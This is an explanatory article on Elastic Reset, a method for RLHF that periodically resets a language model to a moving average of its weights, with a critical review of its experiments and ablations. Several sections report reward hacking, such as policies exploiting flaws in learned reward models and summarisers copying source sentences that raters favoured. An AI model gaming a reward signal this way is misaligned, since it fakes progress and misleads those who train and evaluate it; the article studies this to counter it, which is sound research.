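# Elastic Reset: periodically resetting a language model during reinforcement learning from human feedback

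## What is Elastic Reset, and what problem does it address?

Elastic Reset is a method for training language models with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces text, receives a score (the reward) and changes to score higher. The method aims to increase the reward while losing less of what the model could do before this training. At fixed intervals, it replaces the model in training with a moving average of that model's own past weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts), then resets the average to the model from which training began. Michael Noukhovitch, Samuel Lavoie, Florian Strub and Aaron Courville introduced it in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. In their experiments, on models that were small or are now old, it beat the baselines they chose.

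### Training against a proxy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches a model things that people can recognise but struggle to write down, such as what makes an answer helpful. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Then they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

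The language model in that last step goes by the name of the policy, and θ stands for its weights. The initial model is the policy as it was before reinforcement learning began, with weights θ0. The reward model usually learns from comparisons: a person sees two answers, y1 and y2, to the same prompt x and picks one. Under the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the person picks y1 depends only on the difference between the two scores:

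P(y1 preferred to y2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)]))

Training adjusts the scores r so that these probabilities match the choices people made. The policy then generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them in place of people, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts θ to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This cycle repeats many times, with more answers than human raters could score.

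The recipe can be very effective. In a well-known early result, human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a 175-billion-parameter model that was not. But the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, learned from a limited set of comparisons. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that training itself makes the proxy less reliable. As the policy changes, the reward model has to score answers that are less and less like its training data.

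Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of training a policy against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the proxies and scored them throughout with the gold model, which the policies never trained against. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

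They plotted the gold score against the policy's distance from the initial model. Their measure of distance was the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, here the distributions over answers that the two models give. With d as the square root of that divergence, and a and b as constants that depend on the reward model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

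R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = exp(a/b − 1). Past that point, more training makes the answers worse by the gold standard, even though the score used in training keeps rising. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so their curves peaked later and higher but still turned down.

Several overlapping terms describe this kind of problem. Reward hacking is gaining reward from flaws in the reward signal without doing better at the intended task. Drift is movement of the policy away from the initial model. The alignment tax is the loss of general ability that comes with training on preferences. Some drift is unavoidable, since a policy that stayed exactly at θ0 could not increase its reward. Drift is a problem when the policy loses something useful and its reward improves little.

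Researchers working on dialogue systems had encountered this problem before RLHF became common. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) collects examples from systems that first learned from human text and were then trained only to complete a task. The task score did not reward ordinary English, and the systems drifted away from it. Some lost grammar, turning "is it a cat?" into "is cat?". In others, words changed meaning, and "an old teaching" came to mean an old man. One system agreed to a deal and then carried out a different trade.

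### The KL penalty, and the case against it

The standard remedy charges the policy for moving. In place of the reward model's score r(x,y), training uses

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[πθ(y|x) / πθ0(y|x)]

Here πθ(y|x) is the probability that the policy answers prompt x with y, and πθ0(y|x) is the same probability for the initial model. If the policy is 7.4 times as likely as the initial model to produce some answer, the logarithm of that ratio is about 2, so with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.2 points of reward. An answer that has become less likely gets a small bonus. The average log ratio over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence between the two models, which is never negative, so the whole term is called the KL penalty. The model in the denominator is called the reference model. It is usually the initial model, though some later methods replace it during training with a recent copy of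 the policy.

The penalty changes the goal of training as well as its pace. If a policy could represent any distribution over answers, the one that maximised the penalised reward would give each answer a probability proportional to πθ0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). A large β keeps this distribution close to the initial model whatever the rewards, while a small β lets the rewards determine it almost entirely.

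Gao and colleagues tried several values of β in one setting, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL divergence. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, an effect they called "akin to early stopping". They ran all their other experiments without a penalty. Noukhovitch and colleagues use this result to argue that the penalty slows training without improving the trade-off between reward and drift.

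That is a fair reading, but the experiment was narrow. Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings, and their algorithm, PPO, already restrains how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. The penalty did raise the proxy score that a policy reached at a given KL divergence, but it did not raise the gold score. A method can therefore achieve more proxy reward with less drift without improving quality. The same caution applies to any rival method that reports its success in proxy reward and KL divergence, including Elastic Reset.

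In later work, Wang and colleagues add no explicit KL penalty to their training objective and correct the reward signal instead. They argue that keeping the policy near the initial model can suppress worthwhile improvement and does not fix the faults of the proxy reward. Elastic Reset also leaves the reward model unchanged, but it restrains the policy differently, by periodically resetting it.

### The algorithm

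Besides the policy θ, Elastic Reset keeps a second set of weights, θ̄, which holds an exponential moving average of the policy's past weights. This is the EMA model. It writes no text during training and receives no reward. A decay rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average forgets, and a whole number n sets how many policy steps pass between resets. A run goes like this:

1. Before training, set both θ and θ̄ to the initial weights θ0.
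2. Take one ordinary reinforcement learning step on θ.
3. Update the average: θ̄ ← (1 − η)θ + ηθ̄.
4. After every n steps, set θ ← θ̄, and then set θ̄ ← θ0.
5. Continue from step 2.

Step 4 must set the policy to the average before resetting the average to θ0. In the reverse order, every reset would return the policy to θ0 and erase all its training.

Elastic Reset never resets the value function, which PPO trains alongside the policy to estimate the reward still to come and reduce noise in the updates. After a reset, the policy therefore resumes with a value function trained on the whole run so far. This doesn't apply to algorithms without a value function, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which instead compares several answers to the same prompt.

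Elastic Reset adds little memory use or computation. It needs one extra copy of the trainable weights. That copy isn't used to generate text, so it can be kept in CPU memory, leaving scarce GPU memory free. If developers train only a small set of added weights on top of a frozen model, the copy is small too. Updating the average takes one multiplication and addition for each pair of weights, which is trivial compared with generating and scoring text. Developers have to choose η and n, and each reset can lower the policy's reward, which further training then has to recover.

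Elastic Reset doesn't change the reward, so it can be combined with a KL penalty. The penalty adjusts the reward for each answer, while the reset changes the model's weights directly every n steps.

### A one-parameter example

A one-weight model shows what the two assignments in step 4 do. Suppose θ0 = 0, η = 0.5, n = 3, and every training step adds 1 to the policy.

| Step | Policy after the step | Average after the step | At the reset |
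|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | |
| 3 | 3 | 2.125 | policy falls to 2.125, average returns to 0 |
| 4 | 3.125 | 1.5625 | |
| 5 | 4.125 | 2.84375 | |
| 6 | 5.125 | 3.984375 | policy falls to about 3.98, average returns to 0 |

The policy keeps most of its progress at each reset. If the average had stayed at 2.125 after step 3 instead of going back to 0, it would have reached 2.625, 3.375 and 4.25 over the next three steps, and the policy would have fallen from 5.125 to 4.25. Returning the average to 0 pulled the policy back by about 0.27 more.

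The gap is small after six steps but grows as the run continues. With both assignments, a policy at x after one reset is at 0.875x + 2.125 after the next. Over many cycles, the value after each reset approaches 17, and training raises it to about 20 before the next reset brings it back. If the average is never reset to θ0, the policy gains 2.125 per cycle without limit. That is slower than ordinary training, which gains 3, but nothing keeps the policy near the initial model. Real training does not push a weight the same way at every step, so a real policy would not settle into such a fixed cycle, but the resets still pull it towards θ0, and the pull grows with distance.

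The strength of the pull depends on both η and n. At the moment of a reset, the initial model's share of the average is η to the power n, which is 0.125 in the example. With η = 0.99 and a reset every 100 steps, the share is about 37 per cent. With the same η and a reset every 1,000 steps, it is less than a hundredth of one per cent, so returning the average to θ0 makes almost no difference to the next reset. In that case, a reset just moves the policy back to roughly where it was earlier in training. For a weight moving at a steady rate, the average lags the policy by about η/(1 − η) steps, or 99 steps for η = 0.99.

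### Where the idea came from

Resetting a network during training had already worked in another branch of reinforcement learning. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022), which Courville also co-wrote, showed that agents trained to play video games and control simulated bodies tend to overfit to their earliest experience. In one extreme test, the researchers collected 100 data points, updated an agent on them 100,000 times, and only then began normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million further interactions.

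In a companion test, the researchers took an agent that was failing for the same reason and trained a fresh copy of its network on the agent's stored experience. The fresh copy learned quickly, which showed that the data was good enough but the old network could no longer learn from it.

Their solution was to periodically re-initialise the last layers of the network, or in some cases the whole network, and continue training. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games, this raised one algorithm's average score, taken over the middle half of its runs, from 0.380 to 0.478. Performance collapsed at each reset but recovered, on some tasks within a few thousand steps, because the agent kept its replay buffer, a store of past interactions from which it could relearn. When the researchers also emptied the buffer periodically, the agent performed much worse.

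Elastic Reset also draws on the study of how languages evolve. Iterated learning, a theory from cognitive science, holds that language stays regular because each generation learns it afresh from a limited number of examples. Patterns that a learner can generalise get passed on, while arbitrary quirks tend to drop out. Lu and colleagues, including Strub and Courville, turned this idea into a training method against language drift. They copy a student model to make a teacher, train the teacher for a while on the task reward, and have it produce example outputs. The student then learns to imitate those outputs for a limited number of steps, so that it picks up the teacher's progress but has less chance to memorise its oddities. The improved student starts the next round.

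*Emergent Communication* (Rita, Pietquin, Strub and colleagues, 2022) examines a related failure in signalling games, in which a speaker network sees an object and sends a message, and a listener network has to reconstruct the object from that message. The two networks develop their own code during training. The researchers proved that the training loss splits into two parts. One measures how ambiguous the messages are, and the other, the co-adaptation term, measures how far the listener is from the best possible reading of them. The overfitting occurred in the co-adaptation term, as the speaker and listener adapted to each other in ways that worked for the training objects but failed on new ones. One remedy was to re-initialise the listener after every speaker update and retrain it only until its performance on held-out objects stopped improving. When the researchers controlled the overfitting,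 the languages became more regular and generalised better. A policy fitted to the quirks of one reward model in RLHF is similar to a speaker fitted to one listener, though the analogy is loose because a reward model usually stays fixed while the policy learns.

Weight averaging is the last and oldest component of Elastic Reset. Practitioners have long averaged a network's weights over the course of training to smooth out the noise of single updates. Weights from one training run are normally close enough together for their average to work as a model, whereas averaging two unrelated networks usually gives a useless one. The exponential moving average (EMA) model depends on this closeness.

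Using resets in RLHF required another way to preserve progress, because there was no replay buffer. PPO and related methods train on-policy, which means they learn from text the current policy has just written and discard it after a few updates. A language model reset to θ0 in the middle of a run would have no stored experience to relearn from and would have to regain all its reward through new training. Re-initialising it at random would also erase what it had learned from its original training text. An earlier method for on-policy agents, which Nikishin and colleagues mention, reset the whole network and trained the new one to imitate the old one. Lu and colleagues' students also learn by imitation. Both approaches add a separate training phase to every cycle. Elastic Reset instead stores progress in the averaged weights, so a reset only requires copying weights, and the policy starts its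 next cycle with part of its progress intact.

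## Did it do better than a KL penalty in its authors' experiments?

Noukhovitch and colleagues compared Elastic Reset with a KL penalty in three experiments. They argue that the usual way to compare methods, by their final scores after the same number of training steps, is close to arbitrary. Reward and drift tend to rise together during training, so both final scores depend on when the researchers choose to stop. If one method finishes with more reward and another with less drift, readers can't tell from the final scores which is better.

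In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper on RLHF, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. To make such runs comparable, in some experiments they adjusted β during training to steer the policy towards a chosen divergence. They also plotted reward against KL divergence. In their test task they used a sentiment classifier in place of the human judge, so they knew the reward exactly and could also plot the best possible reward at each divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, used the same kind of plot to compare methods over 22 runs with different settings, evaluating each policy after every 100 training steps.

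The Pareto frontier graph of Noukhovitch and colleagues likewise covers a whole training run. Each evaluation is a point, with reward on one axis and drift on the other, and only the points with the least drift for their level of reward are kept. In an invented example, the policy reaches a reward of 0.55 with a drift of 3, then 0.60 with a drift of 4. After a reset, it passes 0.56 with a drift of 2.9 and later 0.61 with a drift of 3.6. Each of these later points has more reward and less drift than an earlier one, so only the later two stay on the graph. One method clearly beats another if it shows less drift at every level of reward.

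This comparison makes sense for a developer who saves copies of the policy during training and can measure their drift, because that developer can go back to the best copy. But it may slightly overstate the benefit of resets. An ordinary run tends to pass each level of reward once, while a run with two resets can pass it three times, and the lowest of three noisy drift measurements will usually be lower than a single one.

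### Translation through English

The first experiment used the Translation Game, in which one network translates French into English and a second translates that English into German. Only the German counts towards the reward, so training can turn the English into a private code between the two networks.

Lu and colleagues had used the same game to test their remedy for language drift. They first trained the two networks separately on ordinary translations, then together on image captions that exist in all three languages. They scored both the English and the German with BLEU, which measures the overlap of short word sequences with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. The resulting English repeated words and full stops and included made-up words such as "cfighting". When the length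 of the English messages was capped, the English score fell more slowly but still lost 6 points.

Noukhovitch and colleagues ran each method for 50,000 updates with five random seeds. Elastic Reset reset the policy every 23,000 updates. They used REINFORCE, the simplest of the common algorithms for updating a policy from rewards.

| Method | German BLEU (task) | English BLEU (drift) |
|---|---|---|
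| REINFORCE | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| REINFORCE with KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Multitask training | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset scored 0.3 points lower than the KL penalty on German but 5.5 points higher on English. The penalty preserved only 1.2 points more English than no protection. Multitask training, which mixes ordinary supervised translation into the reward training, came closest to Elastic Reset but did worse on both scores. It also needs suitable human translations throughout training, which Elastic Reset doesn't.

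This is the largest gap in any of the three experiments, but its size depends partly on β. A stronger penalty would probably have preserved the English better and improved the German less. Lu and colleagues saw this trade-off when they varied the weight on the supervised part of multitask training. With a weight of 0.1, the German score rose by 11.8 points but the English drifted, while a weight of 5 stopped the drift but left the German score 3.6 points below that of their own method.

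That method, Seeded Iterated Learning, is missing from the table, and it would have been the most interesting comparison. In Lu and colleagues' experiments it raised the German score by 12.6 points with no loss of English. Noukhovitch and colleagues tried to reproduce it and failed. Strub and Courville worked on both papers, so a misunderstanding of the method seems unlikely. A more plausible cause is the change of training algorithm. Lu and colleagues used Gumbel-softmax, which passes the second network's error signal back into the first. They had avoided reinforcement learning because its updates are noisier. Noukhovitch and colleagues used REINFORCE, which gives the first network only a reward. Scores from the two papers also aren't directly comparable. Lu and colleagues' best German score was about 28, below every method in the table. So Elastic Reset beat the baselines that worked in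 this set-up, but these results don't show how it compares with a working version of Seeded Iterated Learning, its closest relative.

The timing of the final evaluation also matters. With a reset every 23,000 updates, the second one falls at update 46,000, and the final scores come 4,000 updates later, less than a fifth of the way through a new cycle. Elastic Reset's English had had little time to drift again, whereas the other policies had been drifting without interruption for 50,000 updates. Evaluating soon after a reset can also lower the German score. Still, the problem that Noukhovitch and colleagues raise about final scores applies to their own table.

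### Positive film reviews

The second experiment used a language model, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, which was already small in 2023. The model receives the opening of a film review from IMDB and has to continue it as positively as possible, even if the opening is negative. This task is part of a benchmark from *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022). A classifier trained on labelled reviews scores the sentiment from 0 to 1, and this score is the reward. The benchmark measures naturalness by perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts the text better.

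Noukhovitch and colleagues trained for 50 epochs with five seeds and reset the policy every 17 epochs. Their final scores are below, alongside some from the original benchmark.

| Study | Method | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 benchmark | GPT-2 before training | 0.489 | 32.17 |
| 2022 benchmark | PPO with KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.82 |
| 2022 benchmark | NLPO with KL penalty | 0.611 | 33.83 |
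| 2022 benchmark | PPO without KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.90 |
| 2023 experiment | PPO with KL penalty | 0.596 | 33.45 |
| 2023 experiment | Elastic Reset | 0.611 | 33.32 |

(NLPO is a variant of PPO that Ramamurthy and colleagues introduced. It limits each choice of word to those that a recent copy of the policy considers likely.)

Elastic Reset's lead over PPO in final scores is too small to mean much. Both gaps, 0.015 in sentiment and 0.13 in perplexity, are within the errors that Noukhovitch and colleagues report. The older results also give reason to discount the lead. PPO's perplexity differs by 0.37 between the two studies, almost three times Elastic Reset's lead, and NLPO had already reached a sentiment of 0.611 in 2022. The claim that Elastic Reset did better on this task therefore depends on the Pareto frontier graph, which shows that it had a better trade-off over the run as a whole.

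The two methods also used different KL penalties, with a β of 0.1 for PPO and 0.001 for Elastic Reset, so PPO's penalty for the same divergence was a hundred times larger. The main comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the resets, although it is fair to give each method the setting that suits it.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also ran a more informative comparison, varying β for both methods. With no penalty, Elastic Reset roughly matched the best result that PPO achieved with one. In the 2022 benchmark, PPO with neither resets nor a penalty raised sentiment to 0.838, but its perplexity rose by almost ten points over the untrained model, and Ramamurthy and colleagues counted this as reward hacking. They listed the IMDB task as one of two, out of seven, that a policy can easily hack. Settings differ between the studies, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but the contrast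 is large. Resets seem able to replace the penalty on this task. The evidence that they work better than the penalty is weaker, and the main result comes from using them with a small penalty.

The timing of the last reset is less of a worry here, because it came at epoch 34, almost a full cycle before the final evaluation at epoch 50. This is also the experiment in which the final scores show no clear lead. That would fit with late resets having made Elastic Reset look better than it is in the other two experiments, though the three differ in too many other ways to tell.

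### A question-answering model

The third experiment was the closest to RLHF as developers practise it. It used StackLLaMA, a public recipe for training the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B to answer questions from the Stack Exchange websites. The reward model was learned from users' votes, and training used a technique called LoRA, which changes only a small set of added weights. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained for 600 epochs, with resets at epochs 260 and 520, and compared the result with PPO and a KL penalty.

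They measured drift using perplexity and pass@1 on HumanEval, which is the percentage of its 164 short programming problems that a model solves at the first attempt. HumanEval is a direct check for an alignment tax because the reward didn't depend on solving these problems.

| | Before training | PPO with KL penalty | Elastic Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in reward | – | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Perplexity | – | 4.62 | 4.57 |
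| HumanEval pass@1 | 11.0 | 7.8 | 11.0 |

PPO lowered the model's programming score by almost a third, while Elastic Reset kept the score intact and achieved about a fifth more reward. If this result holds up, it is the most useful of the three, because it concerns an ability people would want to keep.

This result calls for caution because the gap on HumanEval is only about five problems out of 164, and the gap in perplexity is tiny. The error range on the reward covers three reward models rather than repeated training runs, so it doesn't show how much either method's results might vary from run to run. That is a serious omission for this kind of training. Ziegler and colleagues left error bars off some of their results because they had no estimate of "the largest source of variance (randomness across training runs)". The two smaller experiments are more reliable in this respect because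 they used five seeds each.

The final evaluation again came soon after a reset, 80 epochs into a cycle of 260. This timing may have helped the HumanEval score, but it probably doesn't explain the higher reward, since a reset normally lowers reward for a while.

On the Pareto frontier graph, Elastic Reset had an advantage only at higher levels of reward. An Elastic Reset run is ordinary PPO until the first reset at epoch 260, so the two methods should differ little early on. A developer who wants only a modest gain in reward could stop before that reset and would get no benefit from the method.

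Each run in the three experiments had exactly two resets, so the results don't show whether a policy would keep improving over many more or settle at a fixed distance from the initial model.

### No gold reward model

Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that they used neither a gold reward model nor human evaluation. This matters most for the second and third experiments, where the reward came from a learned model.

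In the IMDB task, the same classifier provides both the training reward and the final sentiment score. If the policy learns to use a phrase that the classifier overrates, both rise, and only an increase in perplexity might reveal the problem. A gold reward model would provide an outside check. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers generally make the gold model much larger than the proxy, to reflect that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

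An easy version of this check already existed for the IMDB task. Ramamurthy and colleagues used a classifier trained on only 10 per cent of the labelled reviews as the reward, then scored the resulting policies with a classifier trained on all of them. PPO's sentiment score barely changed, at 0.598, but its perplexity rose from 33.8 to 35.9. Running the same test with Elastic Reset would have shown whether resets help when the reward is clearly worse than the measure of success.

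Ramamurthy and colleagues also had three people rate each text for quality and fluency. The ratings usually agreed with the automatic scores. Where they didn't, the researchers suspected "reward hacking behaviors undetected by automated metrics". Human ratings have weaknesses too. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on summarising, policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and human labellers liked the results. The researchers thought some labellers might be using copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

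Without that check, the extra reward in the StackLLaMA experiment is limited evidence of improvement, because the gain of 0.96 against 0.81 is in proxy reward, which can rise without any rise in the gold score. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods. They tested reinforcement learning against best-of-n sampling, which draws several answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence but reached a higher peak gold score. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

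English BLEU and HumanEval avoid that problem because they test abilities directly. They are the best evidence in the 2023 paper, but they only measure drift. A policy can keep its English and programming skill while learning to give answers that a reward model overrates, and these experiments would not have detected that. Later researchers used gold reward models to test resets of the reference model, as in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

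## Which part of the method produces the gain?

At each reset, Elastic Reset sets the policy to its average and then returns the average to θ0. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested whether the method needs both changes by running ablations, experiments that leave out one part of a method at a time. Both changes seemed to help on the film reviews, but returning the average to θ0 made almost no difference in the Translation Game.

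### Simpler resets

The researchers compared the full method with two simpler versions on the film reviews. One reset the policy to the average but never reset the average to the initial model, θ0. The other kept no average and reset the policy directly to θ0. The full method beat both on the Pareto frontier graph. Of the two simpler versions, resetting to the average gave the better trade-off at low reward, and resetting to θ0 gave the better one at high reward.

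A plausible explanation is that resetting a policy only to its own average leaves some of the accumulated drift, which then grows and does the most harm late in the run. Resetting to θ0 removes all of the drift, but also all of the reward the policy has gained.

The same comparison in the Translation Game came out differently:

| At each reset | German BLEU (task) | English BLEU (drift) |
|---|---|---|
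| Policy to average, average to θ0 (Elastic Reset) | 33.0 | 36.3 |
| Policy to average only | 32.9 | 36.3 |
| Policy to θ0 | 32.5 | 33.3 |

Resetting the average to θ0 raised the German score by 0.1 points and did not improve the English score. The last row is odd because that policy was reset to undrifted weights 4,000 updates before the final evaluation, yet its English score was three points lower than those of policies reset only to an average.

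The English-to-German network may be responsible, because it is never reset. By then it has trained for 46,000 updates on the first network's drifting English, so a fresh policy may get more reward for returning to that drifted English than the original policy got for first producing it. This is a guess that the ablation doesn't test.

### How much the second change can do

Some algebra shows when returning the average to θ0 can matter. Suppose the average starts a cycle at s and the policy then passes through the weights θ1, θ2, … θn. After n averaging steps the average is

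θ̄ = η^n · s + (1 − η)(θn + η·θn−1 + … + η^(n−1)·θ1)

In the full method, s is θ0. In the simpler version, s is whatever the average was at the last reset; call it a. The average plays no part in training between resets, so for the same random choices the policy's path is identical in both versions. The two averages therefore differ by exactly

η^n · (a − θ0)

All three experiments had two resets each. At the first reset, the versions do the same thing to the policy because both averages started from θ0. The second change could therefore affect the policy only at the second reset, and the size of its effect depended on η^n.

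For the Translation Game, η was 0.99. With one averaging step per update, n is 23,000 and η^n is about 10^−100, so the second change had no effect and the difference of 0.1 in German must be noise.

The other two experiments are harder to interpret because their intervals are given in epochs, and an epoch of PPO usually contains several updates. Noukhovitch and colleagues write that they update the average after every model step, which would make η^n small there too. If the code instead updated it once per epoch, η^n would be large. The description doesn't confirm how often the runs updated the average. The table shows the consequences, which are calculated from the published settings rather than reported in the paper. The last column gives the share of the policy's movement that survives the first reset, assuming the policy moves at a steady rate.

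| Experiment | Assumed averaging | η | n | η^n | Movement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation Game | every update | 0.99 | 23,000 | e^−231 | 99.6% |
| Film reviews | once per epoch | 0.995 | 17 | 0.92 | 4% |
| StackLLaMA | once per epoch | 0.995 | 260 | 0.27 | 44% |

A moderate number of averaging steps per epoch would fit the film-review ablation. At about eight, for example, η^n is roughly a half. With only one step per epoch, the average would barely move from θ0 in 17 epochs, so resetting to the average and resetting to the initial model should have given similar results, but they did not. With hundreds of steps per epoch, η^n would be close to zero, and the full method should have matched the version that resets only to the average. The full method's advantage may also be partly luck, since the second change could not have helped before epoch 34 of 50 if the ablation used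 the same interval as the main experiment.

The Translation Game result is harder to explain. If the averaging ran at every update, each reset took the policy back by only about 99 updates out of 23,000. Yet Elastic Reset finished with an English score 6.7 points higher than plain REINFORCE's. If drift builds up steadily, two resets that each undo less than half a per cent of it can't explain that gap. Either the averaging ran less often than the description suggests, or the average is a much better model than the policy was 99 updates earlier. The second possibility is close to one of the explanations Noukhovitch and colleagues offer.

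### A better-trained value function

Their other explanation concerns PPO's value function, which Elastic Reset never resets. PPO makes an answer more probable if it earned more reward than the value function predicted, and less probable if it earned less. Early in a run the predictions are poor, so many updates make the policy drift without improving its answers much. After a reset, the policy repeats some of that learning with a value function that has already trained for a whole cycle, so fewer updates should be wasted.

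As evidence, Noukhovitch and colleagues show that PPO drifts less when it trains its value function than when the value function stays frozen. This supports the first half of the argument, that better predictions mean less drift, but it is only weak evidence about resets, because neither run needs to include one. A more direct test would be to reset the policy and the value function together and measure how much of the benefit disappears. Another would be to start a new PPO run with a trained value function and never reset anything.

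The inherited value function will also probably be wrong at first, because it learned to predict the rewards of a policy that scored higher than the reset one. Just after a reset, its predictions will tend to be too high, so even fairly good answers will earn less reward than predicted until it adjusts. This mismatch should be worse the further the reset takes the policy back.

The largest gain in the 2023 paper came in the Translation Game, which used REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline, so a value function can't have produced it. That baseline is a running mean of recent rewards and contains no information about which sentences are likely to score well. Later work on resetting the reference model also found gains without a value function. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes them to flatter optima, where small changes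 to the weights reduce reward only slightly.

But the English-to-German network could play a similar role in the game, because it keeps everything it has learned when the policy is reset. In a 2022 workshop paper, *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues froze the French-to-English network and trained only the English-to-German one, using LSTMs, an older type of network. The German score still rose from 18.0 to 25.1. Training both networks raised it to 30.3, so more than half of the total gain was possible without changing the English.

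They also tested whether the second network could still translate ordinary human English, and it could. After training alongside a drifting partner with REINFORCE, it translated human English better than the version trained alongside a frozen partner.

This makes the Translation Game unusually favorable to resets. Moving the first network back towards ordinary English reduces performance only slightly, because the second network has kept its gains and still works on ordinary English. In RLHF the reward model usually stays fixed, so nothing outside the policy gets better at the task during training. A value function only makes the updates less noisy. The game's result may therefore overstate how much a policy reset can help a chatbot.

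### Smoother weights

The remaining explanation is that averaging removes noise. Each update is estimated from a limited batch of answers, so it moves the weights partly towards higher reward and partly in random directions. The random movement adds drift without increasing the reward. Averaging over many updates should keep the useful movement and cancel some of the random movement.

Noukhovitch and colleagues kept a moving average of an ordinary PPO run, with no resets, and evaluated the average in place of the policy. The average had a better trade-off between reward and drift than the policy, though it gained reward more slowly. So part of the benefit comes from averaging alone, and a developer could get that part by saving the average at the end of an ordinary run. Resets also let the policy continue training from the averaged weights, so it doesn't carry the old noise into the next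 cycle, and the method keeps the policy's faster progress instead of lagging as the average does.

Averaging the weights removes most of the noise if they bounce back and forth around a good path, but almost none if each random push adds to the last, as in a random walk. For a pure random walk, an average with η = 0.99 removes only about as much variance as going back 150 steps would, which is less than one per cent after 23,000 steps. Averaging could therefore explain the Translation Game result only if most of the loss of English came from bouncing, and nobody has measured whether it did.

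The idea that noise causes drift goes back to the 2022 workshop paper, where Noukhovitch and colleagues called language drift "a problem of noisy optimization". There they penalised the policy for diverging from its own moving average, instead of the usual penalty for diverging from the initial model, and did not reset anything. Since the average follows the policy, this penalty discourages sudden changes but lets the policy move any distance from the initial model if it moves slowly enough.

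The 2023 paper tested Elastic Reset on the same LSTM version of the game, which allows a rough comparison:

| Method | German BLEU (task) | English BLEU (drift) |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 18.0 | 32.6 |
| First network frozen | 25.1 | 32.6 |
| REINFORCE | 30.3 | 30.0 |
| Multitask training | 28.5 | 32.9 |
| KL penalty towards the average | 29.8 | 32.6 |
| Elastic Reset (2023) | 30.0 | 32.6 |

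The penalty towards the average did almost as well as Elastic Reset without any resets, which casts some doubt on the view that resets are essential. The difference of 0.2 points in German is too small to show which method is better, especially since the two results come from separate papers. Plain REINFORCE lost only 2.6 points of English in this version of the game, so there was little drift to prevent. Both methods prevented all of it, so the comparison can't show which would work better where drift is severe. Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the 2022 experiment with Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and the penalty towards the average again had the highest combined score of the methods they tried. Those methods did not include Elastic Reset, which they had not yet invented.

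The workshop paper also reports results for Seeded Iterated Learning, the earlier method in which students imitate teachers. It reached 24.3 on German and 27.7 on English, worse than plain REINFORCE on both. The researchers worked with the method's inventors for many months but couldn't get a student to outperform its teacher. They had also tried Gumbel-softmax, the training algorithm that Lu and colleagues used, and found similar but slightly worse results in their own game, so the change of algorithm is a less convincing explanation for the failure. Whatever the cause, periodic restarts were not enough by themselves in this set-up. The restarted model also had to keep enough of the policy's progress, which happened with averaged weights but not with imitation.

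### Choosing the interval and the decay

Noukhovitch and colleagues list sensitivity to the reset rate as a limitation of Elastic Reset. This seems inconsistent with their appendix, where they tried resetting every 10, 17, 26 and 35 epochs on the film reviews, and decay rates from 0.95 to 0.999, and found the results fairly robust to both.

A 50-epoch run with a reset interval of 26 or 35, as in the appendix, has room for only one reset. Returning the average to θ0 then can't affect the policy at any decay rate, because no later reset uses the new average. If those runs were the usual length and did about as well as the runs with two resets, returning the average to θ0 contributes little on this task. That would be in tension with the ablation in which the full method beat resetting to the average alone. The appendix's description of the results as "fairly robust" may leave room for a small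 advantage, but probably not for a large one.

The two statements about sensitivity can still both be true, for example if they refer to different measures. Moving a reset by several epochs may barely change a Pareto frontier graph but can change the final score a lot. With a reset interval of 10 epochs, a 50-epoch run would end just as a reset was due.

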